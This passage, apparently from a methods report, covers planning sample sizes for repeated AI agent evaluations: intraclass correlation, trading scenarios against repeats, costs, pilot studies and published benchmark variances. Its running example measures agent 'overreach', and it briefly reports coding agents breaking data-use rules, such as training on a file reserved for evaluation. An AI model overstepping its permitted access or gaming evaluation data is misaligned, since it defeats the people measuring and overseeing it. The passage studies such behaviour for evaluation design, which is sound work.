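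As a quick feasibility check, the number of clusters per arm must exceed the ICC multiplied by the number of people per arm that an individually randomised trial would need. For example, a trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers had 20 midwifery teams per arm and aimed to raise the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. An individually randomised trial would need 385 women per arm. At an ICC of 0.005, the product is 1.9, and 22 women per team are enough. At an ICC of 0.07, the product is 27, so 20 teams per arm are too few, however many women each team recruits. The smallest rise the trial can then detect is about 12 percentage points, and even that requires 189 women per team.

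For a paired evaluation, the corresponding check is to multiply the number of scenarios needed at one run per version by τ²/(τ² + w). In the developers' case, 121 × 0.19 gives the minimum of 23 scenarios. Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage planners whose design fails the check from lowering the assumed ICC until it passes. Developers could cheat in the same way by assuming a higher κ.

*Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* notes that in medical trials, too, adding clusters often raises power even when the total number of participants stays the same or falls.

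In psychology studies, participants correspond to scenarios and trials to repeats. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* simulates studies of the McGurk effect, an illusion in which watching a speaker's lips changes the syllable that a person hears. Increasing the number of trials per person from 10 to 1,000 had no effect on power, because people differ from each other much more than one person's responses vary. A study needed either 100 participants with ten trials each (1,000 trials in total) or 150 participants with two trials each (300 trials in total).

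In *How Many Participants?* (2023), the psychologist Jeff Miller resampled eight large reaction-time datasets covering 19 effects, keeping the total number of trials constant. For most of the effects, testing many participants with few trials each gave more statistical power than testing few participants with many trials each. The best combination depended on how an effect changed with practice, but practice doesn't affect agents as long as every run starts from a clean environment.

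Geffen, Bland and Sale (2024) argue in *Balance of power* that the number of trials may matter as much as the number of participants in many research contexts. They examine effects that depend on the phase of a brain rhythm. In this report's notation, trials matter more when w/τ² is large.

Psychologists also plan with "power contours", which show the combinations of participants and trials that give equal power. The table of repeats above is one such contour. *Memorization Modulates the Lifespan of Event Files* used contours to choose a sample of 210 participants with only four trials per condition, based on pilot estimates of the standard deviation of 161 ms within participants and 133 ms between them.

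### What a scenario costs

Scenarios are rarely free. Someone has to write the files, set up the tools and check the scoring rule. Let c_s be the cost of one scenario and c_r the cost of one run, including any grading. Since both versions run r times on each scenario, a design with n scenarios costs n(c_s + 2rc_r). Substituting the sample-size formula for n makes the total proportional to

(τ² + w/r)(c_s + 2rc_r) = τ²c_s + 2wc_r + 2τ²c_r × r + wc_s/r.

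Only the last two terms depend on r. One rises with r and the other falls, and setting the derivative to zero gives

r* = √(w × c_s / (2τ² × c_r)).

This formula does not include the significance level, the power or the size of the change, so developers who need more precision should add scenarios and keep the number of repeats the same.

If each run costs $2, r* is 4.6 for a scenario that costs $20 and 14.7 for one that costs $200. The next table gives the total cost of reaching 80% power, with the number of scenarios rounded up.

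| Repeats r | Total cost, $20 scenarios | Total cost, $200 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,904 | $24,684 |
| 2 | $2,016 | $14,976 |
| 3 | $1,792 | $11,872 |
| 5 | $1,720 | $9,460 |
| 10 | $1,980 | $7,920 |
| 15 | $2,400 | $7,800 |
| 20 | $2,800 | $7,840 |

The total cost changes little when the number of repeats, r, is near its optimum, r*. For $200 scenarios, anything from 10 to 20 repeats costs within 4% of the minimum. The two terms in the total that contain r add up to √(ab) × (r/r* + r*/r), where a = τ²c_s and b = 2wc_r are the two fixed terms. Using half or twice the optimal number of repeats raises this sum by a quarter. At the optimum the sum is 2√(ab), which is never more than a + b, so it makes up at most half of the total. The total therefore rises by at most 12.5%.

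Planners can therefore work with a rough value of w/τ². If their guess is wrong by a factor of four, r* is wrong by a factor of two, and the penalty is at most 12.5%. The number of scenarios is much more sensitive to a wrong guess, because it depends directly on τ².

A single run per version is the cheapest design only if a scenario costs less than 4τ²c_r/w, the break-even price between r = 1 and r = 2 in the cost formula. Here that price is $1.86, slightly less than the cost of one run. Hand-written scenarios will always cost more than that. Program-generated scenarios might not, but they are likely to come in families.

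In this example, version A has more run noise than version B (0.08 against 0.045), so in theory it should get a third more repeats than B. At $20 per scenario, that would save only about 1% of the cost.

The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab sets out a similar optimisation for benchmarks in which items are cheap and human raters are expensive. According to the chapter, items and raters can substitute for each other only up to a point. In agent evaluations, scenarios usually cost more than repeated runs, which is the main reason to repeat runs at all.

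### When no more scenarios are available

A team may be unable to add scenarios because it uses an existing benchmark or because its scenario writers have moved on to other work. If it wants to make a claim about scenarios in general, the floor still applies, and adding repeats is the main way to get closer to it. The developers' 30 scenarios with ten repeats have 77% power. To reach 80%, they would need 14 repeats, or 840 runs, while 33 scenarios with ten repeats would take 660 runs. At $2 per run, the extra repeats are cheaper than three new scenarios only if writing each scenario costs more than $120.

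Rewording the same task is another option. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of dividing a budget of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Calling each question once reduced the error until the questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. A strategy based on estimated variances also used all the questions first, then moved on to variants of the prompt. A reworded scenario cannot replace a new one, because it belongs to the same family as the original. But part of τ² may come from accidents of wording, which rewording averages out and exact repeats do not.

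### When the scenarios are the whole target

A regression suite tests whether behaviour changed on the scenarios it contains, so τ² drops out and the variance is w/(n × r). This variance has no floor, and every fourfold increase in repeats halves the minimum detectable change. With 30 scenarios, that change is 18.1 points at one run per version, 9.0 at four, 5.7 at ten and 2.9 at 40.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) illustrate the difference between the two targets in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, using simulated data from 20 tasks. With 20 runs per task, the standard error was 2.0 points for the average over those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for the average over the population of tasks. More runs per task could bring the first standard error as close to zero as desired, but could reduce the second only to about 7.1 points.

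A claim can also be about a fixed bank of N scenarios from which the developers draw n at random. The effect variance is then multiplied by (1 − n/N), which reaches zero when they use the whole bank. Drawing 30 scenarios from a bank of 60, with ten repeats, gives a minimum detectable change of 8.4 points, compared with 10.4 for a claim about scenarios in general. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for dividing calls between items and repeats when the target is fixed, assuming that the variances are known.

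When the target is fixed, some repeats are also needed to estimate the error bar. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the average of all 4,400 results. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but an evaluator with only those runs cannot know that the others would agree and has to report a wide interval. Their design runs every task once, repeats a random 220 of them, and uses the number of disagreements to bound the error. On recorded results from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, its intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling the same number of runs (1,100) at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

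The developers have a milder version of this problem. With one run per version, the variance of the differences is τ² + w, but only w matters for their interval, so the interval would be about 11% too wide.

Scenarios need not all get the same number of repeats. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, suggests Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling that repeats each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. In the first section's invented table, version A had 15 scenarios on which it always or never overreached. Moving their runs to the other 15 scenarios would halve the variance of version A's rate without adding runs.

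Noisy scenarios are hard to identify from a few runs. *Position* estimates the standard deviations from a first round of runs, but a scenario with a 20% propensity gives the same result twice in a row 68% of the time. After a first round of two runs, Neyman allocation would treat most such scenarios as noiseless and give them no further runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than equal repeats. Equal repeats are safer for developers who have only a few runs per scenario on which to base the allocation.

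### When the two versions behave almost alike

The best number of repeats depends strongly on κ. In the next table, the rates stay at 20% and 10%, the ICC at 0.5 and the cost per run at $2.

| Cross-version correlation κ | w/τ² | Fewest scenarios possible | r* at $20 per scenario | r* at $200 per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 52 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 23 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
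| 0.9 | 7.4 | 14 | 6.1 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 11.2 | 35.4 |

Four scenarios are too few for an evaluation, even if the normal approximation allows it. But when κ is close to 1, developers can keep replacing scenarios with repeats well past the point where this would otherwise stop helping. κ is most likely to be close to 1 when the change being tested hardly affects the behaviour being measured. When two versions have equal rates and equal ICCs, w/τ² is (1 − ρ)/(ρ(1 − κ)), which grows without limit as κ approaches 1.

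The refusal test may be such a case, since the developers hope their safeguard won't change refusals. If κ is 0.8, as assumed earlier, w/τ² is 5 and the floor is 45 scenarios. When each scenario costs $20, the cheapest design has five repeats per version, with 90 scenarios and 900 runs, and costs $3,600. The design with 268 scenarios and one run per version would cost $6,432.

### Repeats that serve another purpose

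An average can hide scenarios on which the new version is worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model from the Qwen family before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on simulated business tasks. In the banking domain, its pass rate rose by 14.5 points, yet the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. On 46 tasks, the 95% interval for the change, whether up or down, excluded zero; chance alone would produce about five such tasks. One run of each task per version would not have been enough to distinguish these tasks from those whose results changed by chance.

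Finding unstable scenarios takes more repeats than measuring the average does. If an agent overreaches in 20% of runs on a scenario, the chance of seeing it happen at least once is 67% with five runs, 89% with ten and 96% with 14. A team that wants a list of scenarios to fix may reasonably run 15 repeats where r* is five, but it should count the extra runs as part of making the list, because they add little to the power of the comparison. The team can also save money by repeating only the scenarios that look suspicious after the main test, as long as it leaves those repeats out of the test.

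### Scenario families add another floor

So far every scenario has counted as an independent draw. If the developers build m scenarios from each of F templates, τ² splits into two parts. One is the variance between families in their average change, τ_f², and the other is the variance between scenarios within a family, τ_s². The variance of the measured change becomes

τ_f²/F + τ_s²/(F × m) + w/(F × m × r).

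More repeats shrink only the run-noise term. More scenarios per family shrink both that term and the τ_s² term. Only adding families shrinks τ_f²/F.

Suppose half of the developers' τ² lies between families, and they run 120 scenarios once per version. If every scenario has its own template, power is 80%. It falls to 73% with 40 templates, 66% with 24 and 54% with 12. With 12 templates, the minimum detectable change stays above 9.7 points however many scenarios and repeats the developers add. If they also ignored the families in the analysis, a safeguard with no average effect would produce a false positive about 15% of the time. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this.

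The size of τ_f² depends on what the families have in common. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that in its MMLU analysis, differences between categories contributed only 7.7% of the variance of the score, while differences between questions within a category contributed 72.2%. A planner, though, needs the variance of a *change* in score. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the gain from fine-tuning was 3.9 points in retail, between 8.6 and 9.3 in three other domains, and 14.5 in banking. The standard deviation across the five domains is 3.8 points, which alone gives a standard error of 1.7 points for a claim about business domains in general. Part of that spread is noise from having only about 100 tasks in each domain, but more runs on the same tasks would not remove the rest.

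The cost argument also applies to families. Suppose a new template costs $100, each scenario built from it costs $20 and half of τ² again lies between families. τ_s² then replaces τ² in the formula for r*. The best number of repeats rises from five to seven because another scenario from the same template is now worth less. The best number of scenarios per template is about two. The developers would need 25 templates, 50 scenarios and 700 runs, which would cost $4,900. If they instead built ten scenarios from each template and ran each version once, they would need 23 templates, 230 scenarios and 460 runs, which would cost $7,820.

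## Experiments that repeat the same agent runs

The developers assume an ICC of 0.5 in their plan, but they have never run an agent repeatedly on the same scenario. Several research groups have done so, mostly on capability benchmarks. Their results show which ICCs are realistic and how much a benchmark score varies when the same evaluation is repeated unchanged.

### Sixty-four runs per question

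In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran web-search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks with three levels of difficulty. They also ran eight model configurations 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. The next table shows their GAIA results, with the last two columns calculated from their published variances and ICCs.

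| GAIA level and model | Success rate | ICC | Variance within questions | Chance that two runs of a question disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 13% |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 19% |

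At an ICC of 0.774, GPT-5's 3,392 runs on the 53 Level 1 questions give roughly as much information about questions of this kind as 68 independent runs.

These estimates have wide margins of error, since Level 3 has only 26 questions and the FRAMES sample only 50. Newer models have also replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5. But the middle of the range looks stable. On 50 questions drawn from all of GAIA, seven models had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.77, and a "deep research" agent that ran eight times per question had 0.62 on GAIA and 0.66 on FRAMES. (The paper also claims that the ICC converges after 8 to 32 runs, which matters for pilot studies.)

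### A low ICC does not always mean an erratic agent

The paper calls GPT-4o's single-run results at Level 3 essentially unreliable, because an ICC of 0.304 means that 70% of the variance is randomness between runs. Yet the table shows that GPT-4o's runs disagreed least often at Level 3. The model fails nearly every time, so there is little variance of any kind. After a failed run, the next run on the same question also fails about 95% of the time, while after a success, the next run succeeds only about 35% of the time.

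Rare behaviour has a low ICC if no scenario triggers it reliably. Suppose an agent's propensity to overreach, p, is at most 0.2 on every scenario, and call the average of p the rate. The average of p² is then at most 0.2 × rate, so the variance of p is at most rate × (0.2 − rate). Dividing by rate × (1 − rate) gives an ICC below 0.2.

Two agents can have the same ICC but differ in how often two runs of the same scenario give different results. For example, one hypothetical agent overreaches in 20% of runs on half of its scenarios and never on the rest. Another overreaches in a third of runs on half of its scenarios and in two thirds on the rest. Both have an ICC of 0.11, but two runs of the same scenario give different results 16% of the time for the first agent and 44% for the second.

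GPT-5 with search looks erratic on FRAMES. It had the highest success rate there, 77%, but the lowest ICC, 0.496. Two of its runs on the same question disagreed about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o with search. For sample-size planning, the variance within questions is more useful to publish than the ICC, because w is the sum of that variance for the two versions.

### Two standard errors for the same score

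Mustahsan and colleagues give two contradictory formulas for the uncertainty of a success rate. One divides rate × (1 − rate) by the total number of runs, which treats all runs as independent. The other is the variance split from the first section, in which repeated runs reduce only the within-question part of the variance.

For GPT-4o at Level 1, the independent-runs formula gives a 95% interval of ±1.4 points, and the variance split gives ±8.6. The paper reports ±8.7, so its results evidently don't come from the independent-runs formula. A reader who copies that formula from the paper would report an interval six times too narrow for a claim about questions of this kind. Like any pooled interval, it would also be too wide for a claim about these 53 questions alone.

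The paper recommends at least five runs per question because the variance declines with the number of runs. Based on its variance split, increasing the runs from one to five narrows the Level 1 interval from ±11.4 points to ±9.2, and increasing them to 64 narrows it only to ±8.6.

### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

Most benchmark reports give one score from one run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much that score changes when the whole benchmark is run again. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in open-source software and automated tests check the fix. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, for a total of 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, which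 gave 60,000 runs.

Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairs of configurations. It did change the agent's behavior. The success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other. These results support Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

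The paper doesn't report ICCs, but we can estimate them roughly from its figures. If runs are independent, the variance of a score across reruns is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks, 500. DeepSWE-preview scores 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies a within-task variance of 0.11. That is half of the total variance of 0.23, so the ICC is about 0.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2, which scores 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, gives about 0.74. A standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise, but the shares of tasks solved at least once in five attempts and in all five give similar ICCs, about 0.6 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.7 for Devstral-2, if the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution.

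Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs by a power calculation:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score across reruns. With their median σ of 1.5 points, an agent needs about nine runs of the benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, because σ comes from rerunning the same tasks. In the notation of the earlier sections, 2σ² equals w/500, so the formula sets the variance of the change to w/(n × r) and leaves out τ². The test is also unpaired, but pairing would not make it more precise, because a task's difficulty is the same in every rerun and so adds nothing to σ.

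### Many runs of one task

A similar formula appears in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), which reports an experiment with only one task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Their score was the program's AUC, the probability that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Each of six agent-model pairings ran 52 times.

The median standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the whole spread of the six averages, 0.0095. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings on the same model would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate the number of runs per arm as 16 × sd²/gap², which is the previous formula with 2 × 7.85 rounded up to 16. Telling the best agent from the worst takes about 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another.

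No number of runs on one task can show how much results vary between tasks or whether the same agent would win on another task. The study tested one kind of generalisation by rescoring the finished programs on flights from a later year. The advantage of a larger model over a smaller one fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and the number of runs per arm needed to detect it rose from 21 to about 82.

### "Add tasks" and "add runs" answer different questions

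Mustahsan and colleagues advise evaluators with a fixed budget to use as many tasks as possible, with few runs of each. This suits a claim about the general kind of task the benchmark contains. Bjarnason and colleagues advise running the benchmark more times, which suits a claim about the benchmark's own tasks.

The next table applies both targets to a 500-task benchmark. The run noise w is 0.225, based on the median σ from Bjarnason and colleagues. They don't estimate τ², so the table uses 0.029 from the developers' invented case.

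| Runs per task and version | Minimum detectable change on these 500 tasks | Minimum detectable change on tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 2.4 points |
| no limit | 0 | 2.1 points |

At one run per task, the two targets hardly differ, because run noise makes up most of the variance. At nine runs per task, the evaluation has 80% power to detect a 2-point change on these 500 tasks but only about 49% for tasks in general. To reach 80% for tasks in general, it would need about 1,060 tasks at nine runs each. A change that improves the average by a point or two may have a smaller τ² than this. If τ² were 0.01, the floor in the last row would be 1.3 points.

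The advice conflicts less than it seems to. Mustahsan and colleagues add that once a team has used every available task, only more runs can reduce the variance further. Bjarnason and colleagues were in this position, having already used all 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who used a single-task design, say that benchmarks with many tasks and few attempts "answer a different question" from theirs.

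Milletarì and Kundu show the effect of repeated runs by subsampling. They repeatedly draw n runs at random from up to 40 recorded runs of each task and recalculate the success rate and its standard error. Their published figures for the original model on 104 banking tasks imply a standard error of 4.9 percentage points with one run per task, 3.4 with five and about 3.0 with 40. Across their five business domains and two models, the figures imply ICCs from about 0.35 to 0.8.

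The same paper reports a standard error of 1.2 points for the 14.5-point gain in banking. In all five domains, the standard error of the gain matches what run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per task. If the standard errors were calculated from run noise alone, they describe the gain on these tasks and exclude τ². The standard errors beside them, for each model's own rate, include the variance between tasks, so the two targets are easy to confuse. A planner should not use the 1.2 points to estimate τ².

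### What makes identical runs differ

Random sampling of the next word is the most familiar reason that repeated runs differ. Small differences early in a run can grow, because everything the agent writes becomes part of its later input. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

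Runs can differ at temperature zero because servers process requests in batches. The mix of requests in a batch changes the order in which the model adds numbers, which changes rounding errors and occasionally the most likely next word. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of refusals, found that 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly across runs under these conditions. Verdicts on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but these changes nearly cancelled out in the averages.

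Tools and infrastructure also add noise. Mustahsan and colleagues list slow or failing external services, rate limits, retries and timeouts as sources, and they counted any run that exceeded 120 seconds as a wrong answer. *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests car infotainment systems, ran six scenarios five times each. The verdicts were consistent across runs that reached one. The variation came from runs that ended in an error, for example because the agent had used up its retries. The scoring rule for an overreach evaluation therefore needs to cover crashed runs, because counting a crash as "no overreach" would make an infrastructure problem look like good behaviour.

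The noise can be concentrated in some scenarios. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied.

Scorers vary too, especially when another language model does the scoring. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separated this noise from the agent's own by running its judge three times on the same recorded runs. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. Complete reruns of agents built on the same two models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three repetitions are too few to estimate the judge's share of the noise, but it may be large. Judge noise is also easier to reduce, because the judge can score the same run several times without rerunning the agent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026)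 had judges score each question 50 times and found that combining more than about 20 verdicts by majority vote added little.

The provider of a hosted model can also change its software, hardware or routing without changing the model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not hold these constant, so the variation they report includes any such changes.

Comparing a version with itself measures all of this noise together. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) did this with a system that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, by removing components that run after the diagnosis and cannot affect it. On 624 patients, the share of correct first suggestions still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. If the removed component could have affected the diagnosis, its removal would have looked like an improvement.

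### Why runs on the same day may share errors

The sample-size formulas assume that runs on a scenario are independent given the scenario's propensity. A slow server, a failing tool or an updated judge breaks this assumption, because it affects many runs at once.

Suppose the developers run version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday, and daily conditions shift the overreach rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the versions has an additional standard error of 2.8 points, which running more scenarios or repeats on those days would not reduce. A design planned for 80% power to detect a 10-point fall would have only 59% power. If the analysis ignored the day effect, a safeguard that did nothing would give a false positive about 12% of the time.

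Running both versions on the same day, in alternation, cancels the part of the shift that affects both equally. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* did this by measuring the conditions it compared within a single job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their larger model a day after the smaller one and checked for a shift afterwards. The first and second halves of the larger model's runs had the same average to four decimals, and an earlier experiment that ran both models over the same period had found a gain of similar size. They conclude that a shift is unlikely but not impossible.

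Running all ten repeats of a scenario back to back can inflate the ICC, because a short outage can spoil all ten and look like a property of the scenario. Running every scenario once before starting the second round of repeats spreads such errors across scenarios.

### Refusal and overreach

No study published in 2026 appears to report an ICC for repeated runs of one agent on refusal or overreach scenarios. It might be possible to calculate one from the data in *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, if the study ran the same configuration more than once per scenario.

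The nearest published value comes from *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested chat models on biology prompts and found that the identity of the prompt explained only 2.2% of the variance in refusals (an ICC of 0.022). This ICC pools many models, so differences between models count as variance within a prompt. If one model refused every prompt and another refused none, the pooled ICC would be zero, even though each model would give the same result on every run. The pooled value therefore can't be used to estimate how similar repeated runs of a single agent are.

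*Who Gets Named* (2026), which measured whether models name particular individuals in their answers, has the same limitation. Every prompt went to every model, so the runs that share a prompt again come from different models. The study found an ICC of 0.258, which made its 2,400 runs equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Some published metrics have similar names but measure other things. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the ICC is the share of variance that comes from differences between agent configurations, not between scenarios. The "outcome consistency" score in Princeton's *Methodology*, a guide to agent reliability metrics, is the share of tasks on which all runs agree, because its formula looks like a variance ratio but gives zero to any task with both successes and failures. That share tends to fall as the number of runs rises, even if the agent is unchanged.

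The ICC for refusals can be estimated indirectly from how often models switch between refusing and complying across seeds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent harmful prompts to chat models with five random seeds each. At temperature 1.0, the models refused in some runs and complied in others on 12% to 24% of prompts. With five runs, a 4–1 split corresponds to a within-prompt variance of 0.2 and a 3–2 split to 0.3, so the average within-prompt variance was between 0.024 and 0.072. For a model that refuses between 20% and 80% of prompts, this would imply an ICC of at least 0.55. However, most prompts drew consistent refusals, so the overall refusal rates may lie outside that range and the ICC may be lower. Some of the switches also came from the judge rather than the models.

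Studies that report failures over repeated attempts may contain a usable ICC without stating it. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, reports Fail@k, the share of test configurations in which at least one of k runs ends in an unsafe action. The first two values are enough:

ICC = (2 × Fail@1 − Fail@2 − Fail@1²) / (Fail@1 × (1 − Fail@1)).

Version A in the first section's invented table would have a Fail@1 of 20% and a Fail@2 of 28%, which again gives an ICC of 0.5.

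Other published safety results omit a number needed for the calculation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, reports that 71.3% of one model's unmet goals and broken safety constraints recurred in at least one of two other runs. That figure can't be converted into an ICC without the overall failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an older example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so even the rate per run is unknown.

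The flight-delay experiment comes closest to measuring overreach repeatedly. Its instructions limited which data the agents could use, and ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. One agent broke them in five of its 52 runs, and another with the same underlying model broke them in none of its 52. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.057 for that difference. The comparison is therefore uncertain even with 52 runs per agent, and it covers only one scenario.

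### What capability benchmarks can lend

ICCs between about 0.3 and 0.8 are common for agents on capability benchmarks, and the developers can check whether their plan holds across that range. At a cross-version correlation κ of 0.8 and one run per version, they would need about 151 scenarios at an ICC of 0.3 and 76 at 0.8. With five repeats, the number at which the ICC has almost no effect on the sample size for this κ, they would need 42 scenarios at an ICC of 0.3 and 45 at 0.8.

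The developers cannot estimate κ or τ² for a safeguard from the benchmarks. Both depend on which scenarios the safeguard changes, and a model's success at fixing software is a poor guide to that. The developers have to estimate them by running both versions on some of their own scenarios.

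## Estimating the variances from a pilot study

Before committing to a design, the developers run a pilot to replace the assumed values of w and τ² with estimates. They run both versions several times on a dozen of their own scenarios. A pilot of this size gives a fairly good estimate of w but only a rough one of τ², so they also need a way to plan when τ² is uncertain.

### From counts to variances

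On each of n scenarios, the share of a version's r runs that overreach is its observed rate, p̂. One-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) reduces these rates to two numbers:

- MSW, the mean square within scenarios, is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × r/(r − 1).
- MSB, the mean square between scenarios, is r times the sample variance of the observed rates.

MSW estimates the within-scenario variance. MSB mixes both kinds of variance, because observed rates differ by luck even when the propensities are equal. Its expected value is r times the between-scenario variance plus the within-scenario variance. Subtracting MSW therefore isolates the between-scenario part, and the estimated ICC is

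ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (r − 1)MSW).

The paired estimate uses the same subtraction. Let s²_D be the sample variance, across scenarios, of the difference between the two versions' observed rates. Its expected value is τ² + w/r, so

τ² = s²_D − w/r,

where w is the sum of the two versions' MSW.

With one run per version, r − 1 is zero, so MSW is undefined and the pilot can estimate only the sum τ² + w, as in McNemar's design. Zhou and colleagues consider repeated runs on their coding benchmark more useful for separating the variances than for improving precision.

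A pilot of version A alone gives no information about τ². Given version A's results in the example below, and assuming B has the same variances, detecting a 10-point change would require 58 scenarios with four repeats each if κ is 0.9, and 252 if κ is 0. If the safeguard doesn't exist yet, the developers can pilot a prototype. An earlier pair of versions is a weaker substitute, because τ² depends on which scenarios a particular change affects.

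Crashed runs leave some scenarios with fewer results than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses the same ANOVA with a corrected between-group variance, and includes only groups with at least three completed runs. It also calculates the ICC for genuine attempts only, but warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the variance estimate. Dropping refused runs before calculating the variance of overreach would create the same problem.

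### A pilot of 12 scenarios

Suppose the developers run each version four times on 12 scenarios and count the runs that overreach.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Version B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

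The calculation for each version is as follows.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach rate | 15/48 = 31.3% | 8/48 = 16.7% |
| Variance of the observed rates | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| MSB (four times that variance) | 0.642 | 0.379 |
| MSW | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| ICC | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The run noise w is 0.090 + 0.069, which comes to 0.160 when the terms are added before rounding. Dividing the differences by four turns them into rates, which have a variance s²_D of 0.096. The effect variance τ² is therefore 0.096 − 0.160/4 = 0.056, and the implied κ is 0.77.

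To detect a 10-point change with 80% power at four repeats, the sample-size formula gives 76 scenarios, compared with 48 under the developers' earlier assumptions. If the main study also uses four repeats, s²_D is the only variance needed. The separate estimates of τ² and w are used to calculate the number of scenarios for other numbers of repeats, which is 170 at one repeat, 107 at two and 57 at ten. With fewer than 45 scenarios, no number of repeats would be enough.

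These results depend heavily on scenarios 10 and 11, where version A overreached three more times than B. Leaving out either one halves τ² to 0.028 and reduces the number of scenarios needed at four repeats from 76 to 52.

The ICC is also uncertain. The usual interval, based on the ratio MSB/MSW and the F distribution, runs from 0.33 to 0.84 for version A. It assumes normally distributed data, so it is only a rough guide for counts out of four. The pilot is useful mainly for estimating τ². It adds almost nothing to what the developers knew about the ICC, because the capability benchmarks in the previous section had already suggested a range of 0.3 to 0.8.

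### When the estimate is negative

The estimate of τ² is negative when s²_D happens to be smaller than w/r. With the values the developers assumed before the pilot (τ² = 0.029 and w = 0.125), this would happen in roughly a quarter of 12-scenario pilots with two repeats and roughly one in nine with four repeats.

A negative estimate means that the pilot could not distinguish τ² from zero. It is not evidence that the safeguard changes every scenario equally. Zhou and colleagues' method replaces a negative between-problem variance with zero, although none of the 16 models in their study produced one. The models' solve rates varied greatly from problem to problem, so that variance was far from zero. τ², the variance that remains after pairing, will often be closer to zero.

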